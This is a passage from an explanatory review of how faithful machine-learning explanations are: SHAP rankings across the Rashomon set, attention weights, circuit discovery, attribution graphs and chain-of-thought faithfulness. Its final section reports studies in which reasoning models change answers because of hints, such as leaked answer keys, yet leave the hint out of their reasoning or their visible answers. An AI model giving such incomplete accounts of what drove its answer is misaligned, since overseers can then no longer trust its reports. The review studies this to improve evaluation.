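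One experiment used artificial data with 50 features in ten correlated groups. It repeated each procedure 50 times and measured how well the importance rankings agreed. When the correlation within groups was 0.9, the average rank correlation between repeats was 0.958 for the best of 30 tuned models and 0.938 for one very large model of about 15,000 trees. Averaging SHAP values over 30 models trained separately with different seeds raised the rank correlation to 0.977.

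The large model also predicted worse, so its length may not be the only reason for its instability. Another experiment tests the mechanism more directly. Importance became steadily more concentrated on one feature in a correlated group as trees were added to a single model, but not when separately trained models with the same total number of trees were averaged.

Each of these repeats drew new data, which can also change a ranking. Caraker and colleagues therefore tested every combination of seven data seeds and seven model seeds. For the tuned single model, the model seed accounted for 40.6% of the variation in importance and the data seed for 37.6%. Averaging reduced the model seed's share to 16.2%.

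How much the rankings vary between runs depends on the data. On breast cancer records, where many measurements describe the same tumour geometry, rankings from repeated runs of the single-model procedure had an average correlation of 0.376. DASH, the averaging method that Caraker and colleagues propose, raised it to 0.925. On California house prices, the average correlation was 0.969 with the single-model procedure and 0.978 with DASH.

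### Reporting many good models

One response is to report how a feature's importance varies across the Rashomon set. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) plots a feature's importance for every model in a set. In one example, a feature based on prior offences ranged from unimportant to most important among decision trees of a single kind. The distribution depends on which models the set includes. The feature's importance was near one extreme or the other in most of those trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in many models from a broader set that included several model types.

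Such a range describes the set of available models rather than the deployed one. It supports a conclusion about the deployed model only when that model is in the set and every model in the set agrees. For example, if no model uses age in a set that includes the bank's model, then the bank's model doesn't use age.

Thackshanaramana summarizes the spread as a reliability score, the average rank correlation between the explanations of models that make the same prediction on a case. When four models scored above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when they scored below 0.5. The score predicts whether another model's explanation would be similar, but it doesn't measure whether the deployed model's explanation is correct.

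### Averaging them

In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and avoid ties all at once. For the two single-sensor alarms, a faithful ranking puts sensor 1 first for one alarm and sensor 2 first for the other, so a ranking that is the same for both must be wrong about one of them or leave the sensors tied. Caraker et al. found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

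DASH trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the inaccurate ones, selects up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values. For the two alarms, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves the sensors tied. This fairly summarizes what an alarm trained in this building might use, but it is wrong about the installed alarm, which ignores one of the sensors. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that averaging changes what is being explained. They recommend using DASH as an audit alongside the deployed model and recording both rankings.

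The averaged Shapley values are exactly the Shapley values of a combined model that averages the individual models' scores, provided all the models use the same background records. A bank that deployed that combined model could give applicants the averaged explanation without misdescribing how it scored them.

An average can also hide disagreement, since (0.5, 0.5) could come from two alarms that each use a different sensor or from two that each use both. Apicella and colleagues therefore advise publishing the spread along with the average.

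*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) applies a similar idea to written explanations. Language models break many explanations into separate claims and count how often each claim recurs. The paper argues that a claim found in most of them is more likely to reflect a real relationship in the data. It answers the objection that the consensus is itself just one explanation by arguing that errors shrink as independent explanations accumulate. But adding explanations would not remove a mistake they all share, and the deployed model may not use a relationship that exists in the data.

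### Consistency tests across models

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, use the set to test explanations instead of combining them. Their tests need no answer key. They check relations that ought to hold between an explanation and the model's behaviour when a feature changes:

- Changing the top-ranked feature should move the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one.
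- If two models share a top feature, changing it should move both predictions in the same direction.
- If two models have different top features, their sensitivities to those features should differ to match.
- Changing a feature with almost no importance should change little.
- The effects of changing the top two features should be in proportion to their attributions.

They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine quality. With SHAP, two models had different top features in only 10% to 12% of comparisons. When the top features differed, the models' sensitivities failed to match the explanations 76% of the time for houses and 66% for wine. A match requires two comparisons to be correct, so random guessing would fail 75% of the time.

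Spieker and colleagues suggest that such differences between explanations often come from SHAP rather than the models. That is possible, but SHAP measures a feature's contribution relative to background data, while the test slightly changes the feature from its current value. When both of the alarm's sensors are on, slightly changing one sensor's value doesn't affect the output, although the Shapley values are correct. Spieker and colleagues accept that a violation calls for investigation and does not by itself prove that an explainer failed.

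LIME gave nearly every model the same top feature. The top feature differed between models in 3% of comparisons on the housing data and under 1% on the wine data. One feature may really dominate, or LIME may miss differences between the models, and agreement across models cannot show which is true.

Three of the five relations can test the deployed model on its own, which an average cannot do. The first relation failed in 6% of cases for houses and in 20% to 26% of cases for wine.

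### Is an explanation of one model arbitrary?

Caraker and colleagues argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that, when features are correlated, using SHAP to check a model for discrimination is no more reliable than a coin flip, because another training seed could reverse the result. In their example, a lender's stated reason for refusing a loan might be income with one seed and debt-to-income ratio with another. Hsu and colleagues argue that regulators and auditors should direct policy at the whole Rashomon set, meaning all the models that perform about equally well.

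But the lender refused this applicant with one specific model. Chance during training determined which features that model uses, and a faithful explanation reports those features. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses sex needs an explanation of that model. If it does and 29 equally accurate alternatives do not, averaging attributions across all 30 shrinks the attribution to sex to a thirtieth of its size. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) examines whether explanations can be used to distinguish such models, which is impossible if the explanation is the same for all of them.

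The lender's choice of model is arbitrary, and the Rashomon set is the right evidence for challenging it. If an equally accurate model in that set would have approved the applicant, or would not have used sex, the lender can be asked why it did not use that model. A faithful explanation of the deployed model cannot show that such an alternative exists.

The applicant also has a practical reason to care about the other models, because paying off a debt may take a year and the bank may have retrained its model by then. Advice based only on today's model may no longer help. A change that would lead to approval under nearly every model in the Rashomon set is safer, because that set is better evidence about the future model than a faithful explanation of the current one.

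## Are explanations drawn from inside the model more faithful?

Black-box methods can't reveal a model's mechanism, so researchers who want to understand it examine activity inside the network. That gives them more evidence, but part of a network can carry useful information, or be enough to produce an answer, without being what caused the model to give that answer.

### The dispute over attention weights

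Many language networks of the 2010s had an attention layer near the end. The network computed a vector hₜ for each word, gave each word a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and based its answer on the weighted average

h = Σ αₜhₜ.

Papers often displayed attention weights as a heat map of the words responsible for the answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this interpretation by changing the attention weights of trained networks while keeping the word vectors and every other parameter the same. In one hostile film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the network's output was 0.01 (strongly negative). With weights that highlighted "was" instead, the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

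These networks read words in sequence, so the vector for "was" probably also carried information about its neighbours. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, the weights matched the gradient much more closely.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained network had produced the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen a new set for each text and bypassed the part of the network that computes the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to predict like the original while attending to different words. They succeeded, but their weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had.

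They then gave both sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) was 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights. On a task about types of anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

The learned attention weights usually pick out informative words, but that doesn't show that a particular prediction depended on those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted Jain and Wallace's finding that the weights agree poorly with other measures of importance. They argued that attention offers one possible explanation among others.

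### How to find and test a circuit

Current language models are transformers, which consist mainly of attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks process each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. A circuit may keep whole components or only some of the edges between them.

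An automated search called ACDC starts with the whole network and ablates one edge at a time. If the model's output probabilities hardly change, the edge stays out of the circuit. Faster methods estimate each edge's effect from gradients. To test the finished circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and calculate how much of the model's performance remains:

share recovered = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(M) − m(∅) ].

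Here m(M) is the average performance of the full model, m(C) that of the circuit, and m(∅) that of the network with everything ablated. Performance is often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If this difference averages 3.5 for the model, 3.2 for the circuit and 0.5 with everything ablated, the circuit recovers 2.7/3, or 90%. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the network, which should recover close to nothing.

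Ablating a component requires a replacement value, just as removing a pixel does. Mean ablation uses the component's average activity over a set of inputs, which no real input may produce. Resample ablation uses the component's activity on a different input, usually one without the pattern the task depends on. Each replacement value is then realistic, but the combination of values from two inputs may not be. The choice of replacement can change how faithful a circuit appears. One well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, recovers 96% of the model's performance under mean ablation and 64% under resample ablation.

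### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

That circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Paul went to the park, and Paul gave a bone to", where the right answer is "Anna". In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits for this task also reproduce the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so an average score barely reflects those prompts. They therefore measured agreement between circuit and model separately on prompts the model got right and those it got wrong. The table gives the results under mean ablation.

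| Circuit | Share of performance recovered | Correct answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (gradient-based) | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (learned by optimisation) | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The test allows only two answers, so a coin flip would match half of the model's errors. These circuits do worse because they usually give the right name when the model gives the wrong one. Two of them recover more than 100% of the model's performance, so they favour the right name more strongly than the model does. A program that always gave the right name would match all of GPT-2's correct answers and none of its errors without explaining anything about GPT-2.

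The three automated methods looked for circuits whose output probabilities matched the model's, whether the model was right or wrong. A reward for right answers therefore doesn't explain why the circuits matched fewer of the model's errors than of its correct answers. Errors made up about 1% of the examples in the search, but that explains only part of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, the share of errors matched rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while the share of correct answers matched fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

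Results on other tasks were mixed. In one task, a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and it is wrong about a third of the time. Under mean ablation, the circuit found by hand matched 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors. Under resample ablation the gap almost closed, but mainly because the circuit now matched only 47.2% of correct answers. An EAP-IG circuit did slightly better on errors (69.4%) than on correct answers (65.6%). On difficult multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1% of the edges in Gemma-2, a Google model, matched 80.3% of correct answers and 54.4% of errors, even though errors made up 38.4% of the examples used to find it.

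Part of the gap may arise because models tend to make mistakes when their two highest logits are close, and a small disturbance can then change the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had a comparable margin between those logits. For Llama-3.1 on the same science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of correct answers with comparable margins. Small margins can therefore account for the whole gap in that case, but in the name task a gap remained for every circuit and type of ablation.

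Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads, at particular positions in the sentence, that the hand-found circuit had left out and that would help it reproduce errors without losing correct answers. They added 63 of these head-position pairs. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the share of errors matched rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while the share of correct answers matched fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of a similar kind matched between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, and biasing the circuit towards the wrong name matched 20.4%. So the gain did not come merely from making the circuit larger or more prone to mistakes.

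Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence, which changes how heads in the original circuit discourage the model from copying the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with its counterpart from a sentence about giving someone a snack, leaving the prompt unchanged. The enlarged circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. Whether Paul gives a bone or a snack is irrelevant to the task, so someone looking only for the parts that solve the task could easily miss this influence.

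The original circuit may still be a good account of how GPT-2 gets names right. But its scope is narrower than the 96% figure would lead a reader to think, and it would be little help to a developer trying to find out why the model fails. Zhang and colleagues describe matching the model's errors as necessary but not sufficient for a circuit that claims to explain the model's behaviour. They studied the omitted heads for only one circuit and one task.

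### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that reproduces all of a model's answers may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list every candidate circuit. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested each of its possible circuits by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 gave perfect answers.

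They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". On average, each perfect circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activity.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that might implement them. They tested these with interchange interventions, replacing activity from one input with activity from another and checking whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

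As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training the same network on several tasks reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. These are toy networks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears.

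Earlier tests had found explanations even in random networks, which have no learned computation to explain. Here the networks had learned the task, and the difficulty is choosing between explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two possible reasons for this difficulty. Underspecification means that there is too little evidence to choose, as when many different probes fit the same few hundred sentences. Restricting the search to simple explanations helps. Overdetermination means that the network contains several causes, each enough to produce the output, and the remedy is to intervene on them.

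The paper's example of overdetermination has the same structure as the two-sensor alarm, but inside a network. The network copies one input signal to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is on. If either unit is ablated, the other still produces every answer correctly. Three circuits therefore pass the usual test: unit 1 alone, unit 2 alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves the two single units, and no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

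If we force unit 1 on while the input signal is off, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only unit 2 predicts 0. Forcing unit 2 on likewise rules out the circuit containing only unit 1, so only the circuit with both units predicts every result. The reverse test also rules out the single-unit circuits, because ablating either unit alone leaves performance intact. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits, and backup routes may operate only on some inputs.

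Méloux and colleagues consider whether having several explanations matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that lets them do so. But a perfect score doesn't establish which mechanism the network uses if another explanation, describing a different mechanism, also scores perfectly.

### Different circuits, same computation?

Two circuits can look different as diagrams and still describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. For example, after A B C D, some other words, and then A B C, the answer is D. For each model, they ran ACDC three times on each of five sets of words: rare words, common words, two groups in between, and a mixture, which gave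 75 circuits in total.

In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits came from the search that found them, rather than from word frequency. Two circuits found with words of different frequency shared an average of 37% of the edges that appeared in either one, and two runs on the same frequency group shared only 38%.

Next, they took the edges that ACDC had found in all five conditions and added the edges it had found in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on words from the group where ACDC had found them, and by 73 points on words from the other groups. Edges that looked specialised for rare words were therefore almost as useful for common ones. In every model but the smallest, edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five and the full circuits.

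Bayat Makou and colleagues also used interchange interventions on the models themselves, inserting the activity at the final position of a sequence from one frequency group into a run on a sequence from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activity at least 94% of the time. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. With these tests, they correctly found different circuits for the two rules. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave the same pattern as the copying task.

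This is good evidence against counting every new circuit as a new mechanism, and some of the 85 circuits in the XOR network may also be variations on one computation. But the problem that Méloux and colleagues found remains, since they also identified different algorithms that fitted the same network. The circuits in Pythia are also less interchangeable on single examples than on average. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on only 78% to 93% of examples. The Pythia study didn't test for specialisation at particular word positions or within a component.

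The way circuits are tested can hide these differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. They recommend testing only the selected edges, repeating the search, and keeping the edges that most runs select.

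### Attribution graphs and their error terms

Researchers can know that an attention head matters without knowing what information it passes on. Single units can also be hard to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can instead describe the model using the latents of a sparse autoencoder. These are usually called features, although they are internal to the network and not parts of its input.

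An attribution graph shows how such features influence one another on a particular input. Anthropic's researchers used graphs of this kind to find the two paths by which Claude adds 36 and 59. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapt the method to image generators and set out the steps:

1. Replace each MLP block with a transcoder, a network that predicts the block's output from its input using a small number of active features.
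2. Fix the attention weights, and the scaling factors that keep activity in range, at their values on this input.
3. Pick a target feature and trace its input back to earlier features. With the active features also fixed, everything between them is now linear, so each contribution is the earlier feature's activity times a weight.
4. Repeat for the most influential of those features, then remove weak nodes and edges.

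The transcoder never predicts the block's output perfectly. If the graph ignored what it missed, the replacement would compute something different from the model, and the discrepancy could grow from layer to layer. The method therefore adds an error term, the block's true output minus the transcoder's prediction. The target's input is then exactly

Σ (feature activity × weight) + Σ error contributions + Σ input contributions + constant.

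Suppose two features contribute 6 and 1.5 to a target, the error term contributes 2.5, and nothing else contributes. The total of 10 is exactly what the model computes, but a quarter of it comes from activity that nobody has interpreted. The sum would be exact even if the features were useless, because the error term would then supply the whole total. Researchers should therefore report how much of the target's input comes through error terms.

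A graph also covers only one input, and it takes the attention weights as given, so it can show what information a head passed on but not why the head attended to a particular word. Mazur and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by strengthening or suppressing features while the model generates an image. In one test, changing features chosen from the graph corrected the model's bias towards an object's usual colour more often than changing the target feature alone. The team inspected about 150 graphs and kept the ones that suggested something to test, so their case studies don't show how often a graph is right.

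Arora and colleagues avoid the error terms by using the network's own units. Earlier comparisons measured the output of MLP blocks, where activity is spread over many dimensions. Measuring the units inside the blocks gave circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of scoring the units closed most of the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 units recovered nearly all of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. The circuit consists of parts of the model, but a reader still has to work out what each unit represents.

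### Do feature scores predict the effect of an intervention?

Internal features can also serve as the inputs to an ordinary attribution method. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using sentences from film reviews and a sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 small. They trained probes to predict from the features whether a sentence was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. Then they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit difference ("wonderful" minus "awful").

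| Rank correlation with the measured effect | Linear probe | Small neural network as probe |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, size of the effect | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| SHAP, direction of the effect | −0.05 | −0.16 |
| Linear probe's weights, direction of the effect | 0.41 | – |

SHAP's scores were weakly related to the size of the effects, and their correlations with the direction of the effects were not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the neural-network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient × input agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods was therefore a poor predictor of the effects of the interventions.

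The result for direction probably reflects averaging more than SHAP itself. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average activity in the test sentences and in the background sentences. Both sets were random samples of the same reviews, so that difference should be close to zero and its sign mostly due to chance. The weights alone avoid this problem, and they predicted direction better. Scores for individual sentences also did better than averaged scores, although their correlation with direction was only 0.09 to 0.14 among active features.

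The test also mixed two models, since SHAP explained the probe while the interventions changed GPT-2. A probe can use information that the language model ignores, so SHAP could be right about the probe but wrong about GPT-2. This is a good reason not to present a probe's attributions as an explanation of the language model.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features whose activity had changed, with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance, even though the balance between "wonderful" and "awful" in GPT-2's predictions still moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many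 features slightly, so no single feature changes enough to detect.

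## Does a language model's own account show how it reached its answer?

A chain of thought can help cause the answer, because a language model computes each new word from all the text so far, but a self-explanation written after the answer can't. The self-explanation may still be true, but the model produces it like any other text, by predicting what comes next. Herrewijnen and colleagues think self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, because the model has no information about its own prediction process. This may be too strong, since a transformer's attention heads can draw on activity from earlier in the text, including the activity that produced the answer. But ordinary training does little to reward a model for describing that activity correctly.

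### Adding a hint

In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to prompts, such as an answer suggested by an expert. The hints shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention the hints. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

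Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts this work and extends it to 12 reasoning models with public weights. The test has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence.

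The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases that pass the last step. Young used 498 exam questions and six hints in 41,832 runs. One hint only reordered the options and changed few answers. The other five, written in words, changed 10,276. Young classified these cases in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. The other method accepted any text that contained a telltale phrase, such as "professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

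| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
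| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude's judgement, the overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. QwQ and OLMo-3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

Results for the professor hint depend heavily on the classifier. A chain of thought that notes the professor's opinion and then argues for the same answer on other grounds passes the phrase search, but a judge may reject it. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young reports that agreement between classifiers on this hint had a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of classifier also changes the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first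 of the 12 by phrases and panel but seventh by Claude's judgement.

A faithfulness rate means little without knowing exactly which hints and classifier produced it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the study by Chen, Benton and colleagues. Young suggests three reasons for the higher score: more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model.

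Reasoning models usually put their chain of thought in a separate block of thinking text before the visible answer. Another paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched both parts for words connected with the hint. Among 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted wrong answer, 55.4% had such words only in the thinking text, 32.4% in both parts, 0.5% only in the visible answer, and 11.8% in neither. GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, with hint words in 93.0% of its thinking texts and none of its 819 visible answers.

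The visible answer is clearly a poorer guide than the thinking text to what influenced the model, but the size of the gap is uncertain because longer texts are more likely to match the word lists by accident. Thinking text often runs to thousands of tokens, and the lists include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". Young hypothesizes that the gap is a by-product of training that rewards only correct answers, rather than intentional deception.

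### What the hint test cannot show

A chain of thought can leave out the hint without containing anything false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the test doesn't distinguish false accounts from incomplete ones. A transformer spreads its computation over many components, so any readable account has to omit some of what influenced the answer.

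They gave the test to three small models, and in every setting at least 80% of the chains of thought failed. When they replaced the failed reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. So some of the reasoning that failed the hint test did affect the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that followed the hint would acknowledge it. For the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B when k was 16. They take this as a sign that the model often omits the hint because its account is compressed. But a model that acknowledged the hint in only 13% of responses would reach about the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. A user normally reads one response, which would omit the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava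 reply that the chance barely rose with k for two other hints, which they think random acknowledgement can't explain. But random acknowledgement would also produce this result if the models almost never acknowledged those hints.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Let x be the question and x′ the same question with the hint. Let c be the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, c′ the reasoning it wrote with the hint, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Then

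direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

Suppose p is 0.10 at first. It rises to 0.40 with the hint and the old reasoning, and to 0.35 with the new reasoning and no hint. The direct effect is 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.25. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a significant indirect effect in all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

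This shows that such reasoning can affect the answer, but it doesn't make the reasoning faithful. A hint may lead a model to write a bad argument for B, and that argument may then lead it to answer B. The text passes on the hint's influence without mentioning the hint, so it will still mislead someone who wants to know whether the model defers to professors. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing acknowledgement does not prove unfaithfulness. The model they used to detect acknowledgements found only 31% of those that people found, but their conclusions held when they kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

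The third step of the test can also go wrong. On a hard question, a model may change its answer for unrelated reasons and pick the hinted option by chance. An explanation that leaves out the hint is then correct, but the test counts it as a failure.

Passing the test is also limited evidence, because a model can acknowledge the hint in its chain of thought and misdescribe everything else. A result for one hint also doesn't carry over to others. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash acknowledged hints given as equations far more often than hints given as bare answers. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. As models get better at ignoring misleading hints, fewer cases remain to test.

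### Interfering with the reasoning

A more direct way to find out whether the answer depends on the reasoning is to change the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways with a model of 175 billion parameters:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer.
- They inserted a mistake and had the model continue from there.
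- They reworded the beginning and had the model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole text with dots.

One algebra problem states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those people own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The effect of the reasoning varied greatly between tasks. The full chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems. The dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone does not explain why reasoning helps. Rewording made little difference to performance, which is evidence against the idea that useful information is hidden in the choice of words.

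The stated reasoning may be accurate even if removing it doesn't change the answer. The model may carry out the same steps internally and in the text, and either may be enough to produce the answer, just as an alarm with two sensors still sounds when one is switched off. If the answer does change, that shows that the model used the text, but not that the text correctly describes what the model did. Lanham and colleagues therefore present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness.

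They also found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks, perhaps because they could answer more questions without it. Jia and Mu (2026) offer evidence for that explanation in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step in each, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The table shows the results of 21,238 such continuations by Gemma 2 9B.

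| Task | Accuracy without interference | Ignored the error | Openly corrected it | Carried it through to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH (harder reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Only the last column is dependable. Two people who classified 500 continuations always agreed on whether the model had carried the error through. A language model sorted the other cases into ignored and corrected errors, and rewording its instructions changed the share of ignored errors from 4.0% to 89.2%.

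The model followed the corrupted step more often on tasks that were harder for it. The pattern also held across MMLU subjects, which all have the same format. The model carried the error through in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. Lucky guesses may explain part of this trend, since they are probably more common on hard questions and any disturbance could change them. But continuations that ended in a wrong answer also reused more of the inserted words, as one would expect if the model was following the error.

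The tasks in the table also received different kinds of error, with changed numbers and operators for GSM8K and false statements for the others. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations. False statements on GSM8K led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases, and changed numbers on BBH's multistep arithmetic did so in 64.5%. They attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to task difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. But the kind of error seems to matter a great deal on the arithmetic task, at least, since false statements there had led to wrong answers in only about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

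Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend as difficulty increased. A DeepSeek model trained for reasoning carried fewer errors through overall, and difficulty had less effect on how often it did so. Jia and Mu do not say whether any of this text reflects the models' internal computation.

### Measuring shortcuts around the reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, wanted a measure that does not require a new hint or corruption for every task. They call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. In a faithful case, information travels from P to C and from C to A, with no shortcut from P to A. They set three conditions:

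- C leaves little uncertainty about A, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- For someone who has read C, P adds almost no information about A, so I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
- Changing C changes A.

They estimate the last two conditions from gradients. Let gₜ be the size of the gradient at token t, which measures how sensitive the model's loss on the answer is to that token. Then

prompt share = Σ gₜ over P / Σ gₜ over P, C and A

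reasoning share = Σ gₜ over C / Σ gₜ over P, C and A.

If the gradients add up to 2 over the prompt, 6 over the reasoning and 2 over the answer, the prompt's share is 0.2 and the reasoning's share is 0.6. A high prompt share suggests a shortcut, and a high reasoning share suggests that the model is using its reasoning.

The researchers checked the measures on two models that differed on the hint test. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and both gradient shares ranked Qwen as more faithful. Another measure, which records how far the answer's probabilities move when the model can't attend to its reasoning, incorrectly ranked DeepSeek as more faithful.

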